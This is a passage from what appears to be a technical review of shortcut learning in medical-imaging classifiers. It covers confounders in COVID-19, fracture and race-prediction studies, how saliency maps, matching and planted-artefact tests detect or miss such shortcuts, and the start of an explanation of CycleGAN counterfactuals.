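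They also recommend testing on X-rays taken before the pandemic, where any positive result must be a false alarm. That would catch a model that mistakes other pneumonias for COVID-19. But a network like COVID-Net might pass easily, because its negative examples were also X-rays from before the pandemic.

There is little sign that these models harmed patients. The Allen School reports evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

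## How are shortcuts found when nobody can see them in the image?

Dhont and colleagues concluded that their COVID-19 networks had picked up overall differences in contrast and noise rather than printed text. Cues like these are spread across the whole image, whereas a chest drain is in one part of it. Sharpness affects every edge, contrast affects every boundary between tissues, and detector noise appears everywhere. Signs of a patient's age or sex are also spread across an X-ray, as many small differences in the bones, fat, heart and lungs.

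Someone looking for such a cue by eye would have to notice a slight average difference between two large groups of X-rays that all look normal. Saliency maps reveal little because they compare regions within one image, and every region contains the cue. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model can predict an attribute from the images, which does not require a visible feature, and then run experiments to see whether a disease model uses that information.

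### Networks trained to detect contrast and sharpness

The contrast and sharpness of an X-ray depend on the machine, the manufacturer's image processing and the technologist's settings, so they can reveal where an image came from. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, call these cues intrinsic shortcuts because disease also appears as differences in contrast and fine detail. Developers can crop out a metal marker, but removing the contrast of the lungs would also remove the signs of pneumonia.

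The team trained a separate network to detect each cue. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and divided them at random into two equal groups. They changed the contrast of one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart, then did the same for sharpness. Since the split was random and none of the images showed disease, each network could learn only the difference the team had introduced.

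Each detector then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, which had collected images of infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals over the same months. In one test, the detector had to perform near chance at separating infected from uninfected patients (AUC near 0.5), which would show that it was not responding to the disease. In the other, the team planted a shortcut, an artificial feature tied to the label, by changing the contrast or sharpness of only one group's images. Because the team knew this shortcut was present, the detector had to separate the groups almost perfectly.

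Detectors built on five network designs scored between 0.47 and 0.56 without the planted shortcut. With it, they scored 1.00, or 0.00 (a perfect ranking in reverse) when the team altered the uninfected group instead. The team then applied the detectors to other COVID-19 datasets. The table also shows how well two COVID-19 classifiers performed, one trained on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford images.

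| Dataset | Sharpness detector | Contrast detector | COVIDx classifier | Henry Ford classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | – |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 (internal) |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Valencia (BIMCV) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC (US, several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

A network trained only to judge sharpness, using X-rays of people without disease, separated COVIDx's infected patients from its uninfected ones with an AUC of 0.84. This is strong evidence that COVIDx contained the sharpness cue. Zhang and colleagues describe the Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC datasets as free of these shortcuts, which slightly overstates their results. They say that an AUC significantly different from 0.5 indicates a shortcut, and the contrast detector scored 0.56 on the Valencian images (95%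 confidence interval 0.55 to 0.57). Any such shortcut is weak, however, and the Henry Ford classifier did as well on the Valencian images as on Henry Ford's own.

The evidence that the COVIDx classifier used contrast or sharpness is indirect. The classifier's AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.6 on outside data, but COVIDx's two groups also differed in other ways, such as printed text. The published results do not include a controlled edit, though it would be easy to change the contrast of a test image and see whether the COVID-19 score changes. The method also requires researchers to suspect a cue in advance, because each detector responds to the one cue its designers chose.

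### Matching patients at Mount Sinai

Marcus Badgeley and John Zech, who had worked together on the pneumonia study, next examined hip fractures with colleagues in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had hospital records of how each X-ray was ordered and taken, including the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

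The team first grouped the X-rays by the features that a standard network computed from them, and found that the largest source of variation was the scanner. They then ran attribute prediction tests on 19 variables, five describing the patient and 14 describing the hospital's procedures. All 19 could be predicted better than chance. The easiest task was distinguishing the two most common scanners (AUC 1.00). Whether the X-ray was ordered as a priority (0.79) was about as easy to predict as the fracture itself (0.78). *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper presenting a detection toolkit, gets the scanner result backwards, stating that the scanner predicted fractures with perfect accuracy.

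A model given only data on the hospital's procedures predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding image features did not improve it. But this did not show that the image model worked by recognising the procedures. Badgeley and colleagues could not remove the scanner's effects from an X-ray, so to test this they changed which patients they compared.

Suppose that 80% of X-rays with a fracture come from scanner A, but only 30% of X-rays without a fracture do. A rule that reports a fracture whenever it recognises scanner A has an AUC of ½ (1 + 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75. Without changing the images or the model, an experimenter then selects fracture-free X-rays so that 80% of them also come from scanner A. The scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis, so the rule's AUC drops to ½ (1 + 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.5, while a model that recognises broken bone should do about as well as before.

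To match patients on many variables at once, the team measured how different two patients were using Gower's method, which gives each variable a difference between 0 and 1 and averages them. For a category such as sex, the difference is 0 if the patients are the same and 1 otherwise. For a number such as age, it is the gap between the patients divided by the range in the data. In a sample spanning 90 years of age, two women who differ only by nine years would have a difference of 0.1 on age and 0 on the other four patient variables, which averages to 0.02. For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, the team selected the most similar fracture-free X-ray not already matched, and then ran the same image model on the matched set.

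| Fracture-free X-rays used for comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on these and on hospital procedures | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). If the team had matched only on age and sex, as other researchers who matched their X-rays had done, they would have concluded that confounders hardly mattered. It is less clear which variables the model relied on, because matching on falls and pain also happened to equalise the fracture rate between the two busiest scanners. The drop to 0.67 may therefore partly reflect the scanner rather than the patients' symptoms.

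The model was also unusually prone to this problem. To compare many models quickly, the team used a network already trained on everyday photographs instead of training a full one on hip X-rays. They shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, which may have erased fine cracks in bone, and reduced the network's 2,048 output features to the ten combinations that varied most. A simple formula then predicted fracture from those ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of them, so the formula could hardly avoid using information about the scanner.

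A better fracture detector, built by William Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, passed the same test. It first zooms in on the hip joint and keeps it at high resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly selected and matched patients, although the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on. Matching can therefore provide evidence that a model does not depend on particular confounders, which a saliency map cannot easily do.

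Badgeley and colleagues also point out that an accurate model could cause harm by leading a radiologist to count the same information twice. A radiologist who knows that a patient is 85 and has just fallen may treat the model's score as new evidence, although the score partly reflects those facts. In a simulation, combining the image score with the patient's details as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

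### Race in X-rays

Matching requires a list of candidate cues. In the best-known study of an invisible cue, researchers checked such a list and could not find the one the model was using.

The first clue came from earlier studies, which found that chest X-ray models made more errors for some racial groups, even though radiologists believed that X-rays do not show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, therefore trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99, and it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 when the team tested each network on the other two collections. Networks also did well on chest CT scans (0.96) and less well on mammograms (0.81).

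The team then tested possible explanations by predicting race without the image. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the list of diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model combining age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65, far below the scores of the networks that used images. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team also capped the brightest pixels at 60% intensity to hide bone density. Networks trained on those images still scored about 0.95.

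One result fits this pattern less well. A network trained on patients with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of 0.75, which appears in a summary table but is not discussed in the main text. Disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggest, or the network may have had fewer training images, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding part of it.

Next, the team looked for the type of detail that contained the information. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of light and dark waves, from broad ones that form the outline of the chest to fine ones that form texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves and blurs the picture, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones. The team used these filters to remove some of the waves from each image, rebuilt the image from the rest and trained a new network on the result.

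Performance held up until the blurring was severe, so the cue was probably not just a scanner's fine grain, which blurring should have removed. Performance also held up after high-pass filtering, which should have removed a cue based only on body shape, even when radiologists could not tell that the filtered images were X-rays. But the filter did not necessarily remove the anatomy, because an image that looks blank to a person can still contain faint edges of ribs and lungs.

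Cropping gave similar results. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91 with any one square blacked out. The table shows the results for networks given only one square.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
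| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The top middle square worked as well as the top corners, where hospitals usually place their markers, so the networks did not need a marker. According to both versions of the paper, one square was in most cases nearly as good as the whole image. That is fair for the top row but not for the bottom one, so the information seems to be spread unevenly.

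Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could recognise patients' race from medical images, but could not isolate the responsible feature by location, level of detail or any known confounder. Networks trained on images from a single hospital and a single type of equipment still recognised race, so scanner differences are an unlikely explanation.

A study of heart ultrasound suggests that a network might not need a feature specific to race to predict race. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, could predict sex with an AUC of 0.85 at an outside hospital, but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. They then varied how strongly race was associated with age or sex in the training data. In one version, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. As these imbalances grew, the AUC for race rose from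 0.53 to 0.85, about the level at which the network could recognise age or sex. (The test patients must have had the same imbalance, because recognising sex would not help to predict race in a balanced group.) Making race a confounder for sex had almost no effect on how well the network predicted sex.

Duffy and colleagues' finding shows that a network can appear to recognise race by recognising something else. They caution against extending it to other kinds of image, and it does not explain the chest X-ray results, where age, sex, disease and build together gave only 0.65. The X-ray results could still come from a combination of many small differences, including some that hospitals don't record.

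### Refried beans and knee X-rays

When a network predicts a plausible trait from an image, it may be using real biology or a shortcut. In 2024 Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, avoided this ambiguity by choosing traits that a knee should not reveal. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study of knee disease. Their networks predicted whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans.

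Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the predictions to confounders such as the X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. When the team tried to remove one cue, the network learned another that it had not used before. It could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. The hip fracture team's model could also do this, to a limited extent.

The experiment is a warning for anyone who wants to discover new signs of disease with a neural network, because accurate prediction alone does not distinguish a sign from a shortcut. Some of the information about diet may have come from the patients rather than the machines, though, since diet varies with region, ethnic background and weight, and weight affects the knees. The networks learned to predict diet, so the experiment provides little evidence about which shortcuts an arthritis model would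 use.

### From available to used

The same objection applies to the finding about race. Banerjee and colleagues froze a chest X-ray disease model and trained a new last layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They inferred that disease models are likely to use such cues in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues showed that this test is easy to pass by comparing the results with those of untrained networks, and they also explain why the inference fails.

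Suppose a network summarises each X-ray in two independent numbers, a and b, that vary equally. Disease depends on a + b, and race depends on a − b. A new last layer can calculate race perfectly from the two numbers the disease layer uses. But a + b and a − b are uncorrelated, so the disease score contains no information about race. The attribute prediction test would give the same result whether or not the two scores were related.

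Kim and colleagues found much the same gap for race as for sex. Race was easy to decode from the features (mean AUC 0.83), but subtracting it lowered the AUC for detecting abnormalities by only 0.0015. The subtraction was linear, however, and did not remove all information about race, since a small neural network could still recover it (AUC 0.91). The strength of an attribute's association with the abnormality in the hospital's records predicted how much the attribute mattered better than its decodability did, and accounted for about half of the variation. This suggests that patient records can be more informative than an attribute prediction test.

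Brown and colleagues answer the objection by varying how much information about age their disease model encodes. They do this through the model's second output, which predicts age. During training, each output sends corrections back to the shared part of the network, and the team multiplies the corrections from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared features contain more information about age, a negative factor makes them contain less, and zero leaves an ordinary disease model. The team trained five models with each of 25 factors, 125 in all.

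The researchers then measured how well a new last layer could predict age from each model's frozen features, and how unfair each model was, meaning how steeply its rates of correct and false alarms changed with the patient's age. For fluid around the lungs, the new layer predicted age from the ordinary models' features with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the mean. A consistent relationship between age prediction and unfairness across the 125 models indicates a shortcut.

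The study's most direct evidence comes from models that encoded age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on the age-balanced data, and by 47% in models trained on the age-skewed data. A test of how well age could be predicted from each model would not have distinguished the two groups.

The team also applied the method to race in models that detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (rank correlation 0.47, p < 0.001), and some versions were fairer than the ordinary model and no less accurate. This is better evidence that a disease model uses race than the frozen-layer test provides, but it covers only one diagnosis and one dataset.

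The method requires the hospital to have recorded the attribute, and it gives misleading results if the factors barely change the encoding or if some groups of patients are small. It detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength. Because it compares newly trained models, it tests a training procedure rather than a finished product, so a hospital that has bought a model without its training data cannot use the method to check that model.

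## Can saliency maps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Brown and colleagues could test for age and race only because hospitals had recorded them. Saliency maps don't depend on such records, so in principle one could highlight an unexpected part of an image and reveal a shortcut that nobody had considered. In the cases so far, though, researchers mostly made the maps after they already suspected a shortcut. The map of the metal marker followed the puzzling test scores, and the Heidelberg dermatologists made their heat maps for a study they had already designed to examine ink.

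### How software computes a map

Let F be the model's score for a disease and x_i the brightness of pixel i. A plain gradient map gives each pixel the value

M_i = |∂F/∂x_i|,

which is how fast the score changes when that pixel alone becomes slightly brighter or darker. Two popular variants try to make the map cleaner. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals while tracing the gradient back through the network.

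Gradients can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose a printed tag raises the score in proportion to its brightness, but only up to a brightness of 1. For a tag with a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the tag raised the score. Integrated gradients avoids this by following the score from a baseline image b, usually plain black, to the real image x:

M_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα.

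The integral is the average gradient as the image fades in. For the tag, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second, so the average is 0.5 and M = 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the amount the tag added to the score. Over a whole image, the values add up to F(x) − F(b).

A class activation map works with the network's last image-processing layer. Each channel of this layer responds to some pattern at every position on a coarse grid. If the network averages each channel over the grid and takes a weighted sum, the map's value at position (u, v) is

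M(u, v) = Σ_c w_c A_c(u, v),

where A_c(u, v) is the response of channel c at that position and w_c is the channel's weight in the disease score. Zech and colleagues used a sum of this kind to map the hospital. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other network designs by replacing w_c with the average gradient of the score with respect to channel c. On a 7 × 7 grid, each square covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so these maps are blurry. They can also be wrong: Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, show that most methods of this family can assign importance to parts of an image that the model cannot see.

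### One pixel or all of them

In a hypothetical image of 100 pixels, disease raises the brightness of one central pixel from 0 to 1. Two models each multiply every pixel's brightness by a weight and add up the results.

| | Weight on disease pixel | Weight on corner pixel | Weight on each of the other 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag model | 1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Brightness model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One hospital prints a tag that raises the corner pixel to 1. The tag model gives a healthy patient with the tag a score of 9.9, and a sick patient without it a score of 1. A second hospital has a scanner that brightens every pixel by 1. The brightness model gives a healthy patient from that scanner a score of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and a sick patient from an ordinary scanner a score of 1. The two models are about equally bad, since both score the healthy patient far above the sick one.

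For models this simple, the gradient map is the weights. In the tag model's map, the corner is almost ten times as bright as the disease pixel, so it is easy to notice. In the brightness model's map, the disease pixel is ten times as bright as any other, so the model appears to be using the right evidence. Integrated gradients with a black baseline shows the same pattern. For the healthy patient from the bright scanner, the disease pixel gets an attribution of 1 and every other pixel gets 0.1, although those other pixels together supply 9.9 of the 10.9 points. Adding up the attributions outside the disease pixel would expose the problem, but it would not identify the scanner as the cause.

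Integrated gradients can miss the tag too. In an X-ray without a tag, the corner pixel has a brightness of 0, so its attribution is 9.9 × 0 = 0 and the map looks like a sound model's. A person has to open an image that contains the tag to see the fault.

### Planted shortcuts in hand and knee X-rays

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether someone who receives a finished model could detect a shortcut without knowing what to look for. They used photographs of dogs, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and hand X-rays from which the models judged a child's stage of development. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class, which for the hand X-rays was children who had not reached puberty.

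To confirm which models relied on the shortcut, the team added the artefact to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the planted class. They classified a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and class.

The team then compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays, and the ideal map in it highlights only the artefact.

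| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model shown the tag, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Model that uses the tag and clean model, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Model that uses the blur, and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

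The maps did fairly well when the tag was present and the evaluators knew about it. But the maps of clean models, which ignored the tag, resembled the ideal tag map almost as closely as those of models that used it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean models matched it better (0.76) than those of models that used the tag (0.71). A printed tag has sharp edges and high contrast, so the maps probably highlight it whatever the model has learned. A highlighted marker is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

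The third row covers the images a person would probably open without knowing about the tag. A high score is bad here because it means the faulty model's map looks like a clean model's. Guided backpropagation, the best method for a known tag, did worst in this comparison. The other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the team's rule of thumb, so their maps did change. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps do not alert anyone to the shortcut. That seems right in practice, since a person auditing one model has no clean version to compare it with. But the tables do not give the similarity between the maps of two clean models trained from different random starts, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the shortcut.

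The maps failed on the blurred background even when the evaluators knew where to look, which agrees with the brightness example. The size of the failure is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of them got no warning that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. In this group, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4, while people who saw only the predictions gave both a 4. So the maps made people less confident in the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Warning the other half did not lower the faulty classifier's median of 3 among people who saw the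 maps.

Participants rejected the faulty classifier, giving it a median rating of 2, only when the team had both warned them and shown them results from TCAV. This method measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can test for a tag only after somebody has thought of tags. The team also tried a version that cuts images into segments and treats each one as a candidate concept, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur. The participants were not radiologists and worked with images of dogs, so a doctor looking at X-rays might do better.

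*Post hoc Explanations* helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. In most of the successful demonstrations, including an earlier one by members of the same team, the experimenters already knew about the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown. Its subtitle gives a more optimistic view, that some explanations "may be effective".

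### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared a wider range of methods on a single task, detecting an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. They added an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the diseased training images and to none of the healthy ones. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction across the bottom of the image. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion, so the AUC rose as the artefact became more common, reaching almost 1 at 100%.

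They applied five methods to a standard network: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, a counterfactual generator, LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image in many combinations to estimate how much each part contributes to the score. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then calculates its prediction from the maps with a simple formula. The other five methods explain a prediction only after the network has made it.

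The main measure was the share of the artefact's pixels that fell among the top 10% of pixels in the map. A random map would score about 0.1, and a perfect map would score 1. A second measure was how much the map changed when the team added or removed the artefact.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag, which fits inside one of the blocks that SHAP hides, but did poorly on the thin vertical lines. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation highlighted the artefact about as strongly in models trained without it as in models trained with it.

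Sun and colleagues treat this last result as a false alarm, which agrees with the results for hand X-rays. But the result is ambiguous, because they scored only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the artefact. If they also applied this rule to the clean models, those models did respond to the artefact in the scored images, and the saliency maps correctly highlighted it.

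The researchers recommend SHAP for checking a finished model and consider both SHAP and Attri-Net suitable for finding shortcuts. Their experiment doesn't support claims that broad, because it measured only whether the highlighted area covered an artefact whose position they already knew. They left testing whether people would notice the artefact to future work. All three artefacts were also visible and confined to part of the image, so the results don't apply to cues such as contrast or noise.

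### Finding the disease is a different task

Many evaluations of saliency maps measure how well the highlighted areas overlap with disease and do not involve shortcuts. In *Assessing the trustworthiness of saliency maps for localizing abnormalities in medical imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) found that eight kinds of map located collapsed lungs and pneumonia less accurately than networks built to locate them. Several kinds also barely changed when the team replaced the model's weights with random numbers. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven kinds with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate, but all seven did worse than a human benchmark.

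These results matter to a doctor who wants a map to point out the abnormality. They are a poor guide to whether maps can find shortcuts, because the test scores maps on how well they highlight the disease. If a pneumothorax model used only chest drains, an accurate map would highlight the drain and score badly, while a useless method that highlighted the edge of the lung in every image would score well. Low overlap with the disease can mean that the map is inaccurate or that the model relies on something else in the image.

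High overlap is not reassuring either, since Dack and Dai's maps showed heat over the lungs for a network that only identified the dataset.

### Sorting maps into groups

The best evidence that saliency maps can expose an unsuspected shortcut comes from ordinary photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses accurately.

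The team made maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's score and passes it back to the pixels, one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its share R_j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j.

If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs get shares of 4 and 2. The pixel values add up to the original score.

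The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some images, the other classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it had gone unnoticed. When they removed the tag from horse pictures, the classifier's prediction weakened greatly, and when they added one to a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. The maps led the team to the tag, and the edits confirmed that the classifier relied on it. Having a second model whose maps looked right probably helped.

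A person can inspect only a limited number of maps, so the team developed a method called spectral relevance analysis to sort them. Software shrinks the maps to a common size, measures how similar they are and groups similar ones. It estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links between maps. If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. In real data the groups overlap slightly, so the software looks for a run of small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

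For the horse pictures, the method found four groups: horses with riders, source tags in upright pictures, source tags in wide ones, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The team already knew about the tags, so the neural network's maps for aeroplanes were a better test. These also fell into distinct groups. The maps in one group, which nobody had expected, highlighted the padding that the researchers had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly a uniform blue, like the sky. When the team changed how they padded the images, the network's output changed strongly.

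The team had previously looked through maps for all 20 classes in the collection and missed the padding. Saliency maps did reveal this shortcut to people who did not suspect it, but only after software had sorted the maps and a person had looked at the group and recognised the padding. The method works best for a cue that appears in a few typical places. A difference in contrast, spread over every image from one scanner, might not produce a distinctive group of maps.

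In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) developed this approach into a broader framework for analysing maps from very large datasets. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) adapts a related procedure to medical models and automates part of it, because labelling the affected images takes experts so much time.

### Brain scans

In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) reported a bias in a dataset of two-dimensional slices from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. They propose that the bias came from how radiologists chose the slices. For instance, a pituitary tumour lies at the base of the brain, so a slice that shows one well has to pass through the base. A network could learn to recognise the level of a slice and guess the type of tumour from that.

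This would be an important case for saliency maps if a map had provided the first clue, but Wallis and Buvat do not mention maps in their abstract. They credit "several experiments" in which a classifier reached high accuracy without any information about the tumour. Like the tests that covered the skin lesion or the lungs, these experiments do not show what a network trained on whole images uses. Wallis and Buvat also do not say in the abstract whether they suspected the slices before they began, although they write that no other paper using the dataset had mentioned the bias.

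A saliency map might not have helped much with this shortcut anyway, because the structures that reveal a slice's level are largely inside the brain, where highlighting looks legitimate. Covering parts of the image has the same limitation. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested models that sort brain MRI images into four classes. Their accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points when the researchers removed everything except the brain. When they removed the brain instead, accuracy fell to between 25.8% and 40.3% (guessing would give 25%). The models therefore relied mainly on the brain, but an image of the brain alone still shows which level the slice came from.

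Inspecting the data has exposed other problems in public brain tumour images. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, originally planned to test how well models transfer between public collections. When they checked whether two of the collections overlapped, they found that 82.9% of one was also in the other. The larger collection combines three sources with different mixes of diagnoses, so the source is a confounder.

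Vangala and colleagues measured how strongly an image's source predicted the diagnosis by training a simple program on properties of the image files, such as dimensions, size and compression settings. The program distinguished images with a tumour from images without one with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, about as well as some of the neural networks that analysed the images themselves. The networks never receive these file properties, so the result does not show what information the networks use. But the check takes minutes and requires no one to interpret a heat map.

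*Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer’s disease MRI dataset* (2025) used heat maps to investigate a shortcut that the researchers already suspected. They hypothesised that skull-stripping, a routine step that removes everything except the brain from a scan, introduces features that networks then exploit. They trained identical networks on full scans, stripped scans and versions reduced to black and white, and compared performance and heat maps. The published version, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, concludes that stripping steers networks towards using brain volume. This is at most a borderline shortcut, because loss of brain volume is a recognised sign of Alzheimer's disease.

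### Comparing maps across models

A single saliency map is hard to judge without knowing what a sound model's map would look like. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that uses this comparison to look for shortcuts linked to a recorded attribute such as sex. It uses three models: the disease model being audited (T), a model that predicts the attribute (A), and a baseline disease model (B) trained on data in which the attribute and the disease are roughly unrelated.

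For each model, software makes a saliency map of every test image, usually with Grad-CAM, divides it into regions and ranks the regions by their average heat. The median rank of each region across all the images gives one overall ranking per model. OSCAR then calculates how closely T's ranking follows A's after allowing for what both have in common with B. If r is the correlation between two rankings, this partial correlation is

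ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²) × (1 − r_AB²)).

Suppose T and A each have a correlation of 0.5 with B. If their correlation with each other is 0.25, then ρ is 0, because the baseline accounts for all of their similarity. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, then ρ is (0.8 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.73, which suggests that the disease model uses the same regions as the model that predicts sex.

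The team tested this on CheXpert with a model that detects fluid around the lungs. In the 10,000 training images, almost all the patients with fluid were women and almost all those without it were men. ρ was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions. It fell towards zero as the team added more men with fluid and women without it. The results of an attribute prediction test hardly changed. A new last layer could predict sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the most biased version of one network and 0.909 from the balanced version.

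OSCAR was less successful at locating the shortcut in X-rays. The regions that contributed most to ρ were scattered across the image, and Achara and colleagues think the cue is diffuse, perhaps partly the shadow of breast tissue. When they reduced the influence of these regions on the biased models, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% for one network but fell from 35% to 33% for the other. In photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut, the highlighted regions clustered around the lower face. The same adjustment raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 21% to 75% for one network and from 17% to 38% for the other.

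Researchers can use OSCAR without knowing what the shortcut looks like or where it is, but they have to name the attribute behind it. They also need a record of that attribute for each training image, and enough exceptions to the usual pattern to train a balanced model. For the brain scans in their study, Achara and colleagues had too few patients in the rarer groups to balance the data completely. The images must also be aligned so that a given region shows the same anatomy in each.

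## Have generated counterfactual images discovered shortcuts or illustrated them?

A generated counterfactual image can in principle reveal a difference in colour, texture or brightness across the whole picture, because it shows the change itself, whereas a saliency map only marks regions. Researchers have used two main designs, and only one involves the disease model.

Both designs usually use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated.

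### Translating one set of images into another

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which makes pictures from one collection look like pictures from another. For example, it can learn to turn horses into zebras without matched pairs of photographs.

Let X be a set of X-rays from uninfected patients and Y a set from infected ones. One generator, G, makes images from X look like images from Y, and a second, F, does the reverse. Each set has its own discriminator. If D(y) is the probability that the discriminator for Y assigns to an image being a real member of Y, the adversarial loss for G is

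average of log D(y) over real images y + average of log(1 − D(G(x))) over translated images G(x).

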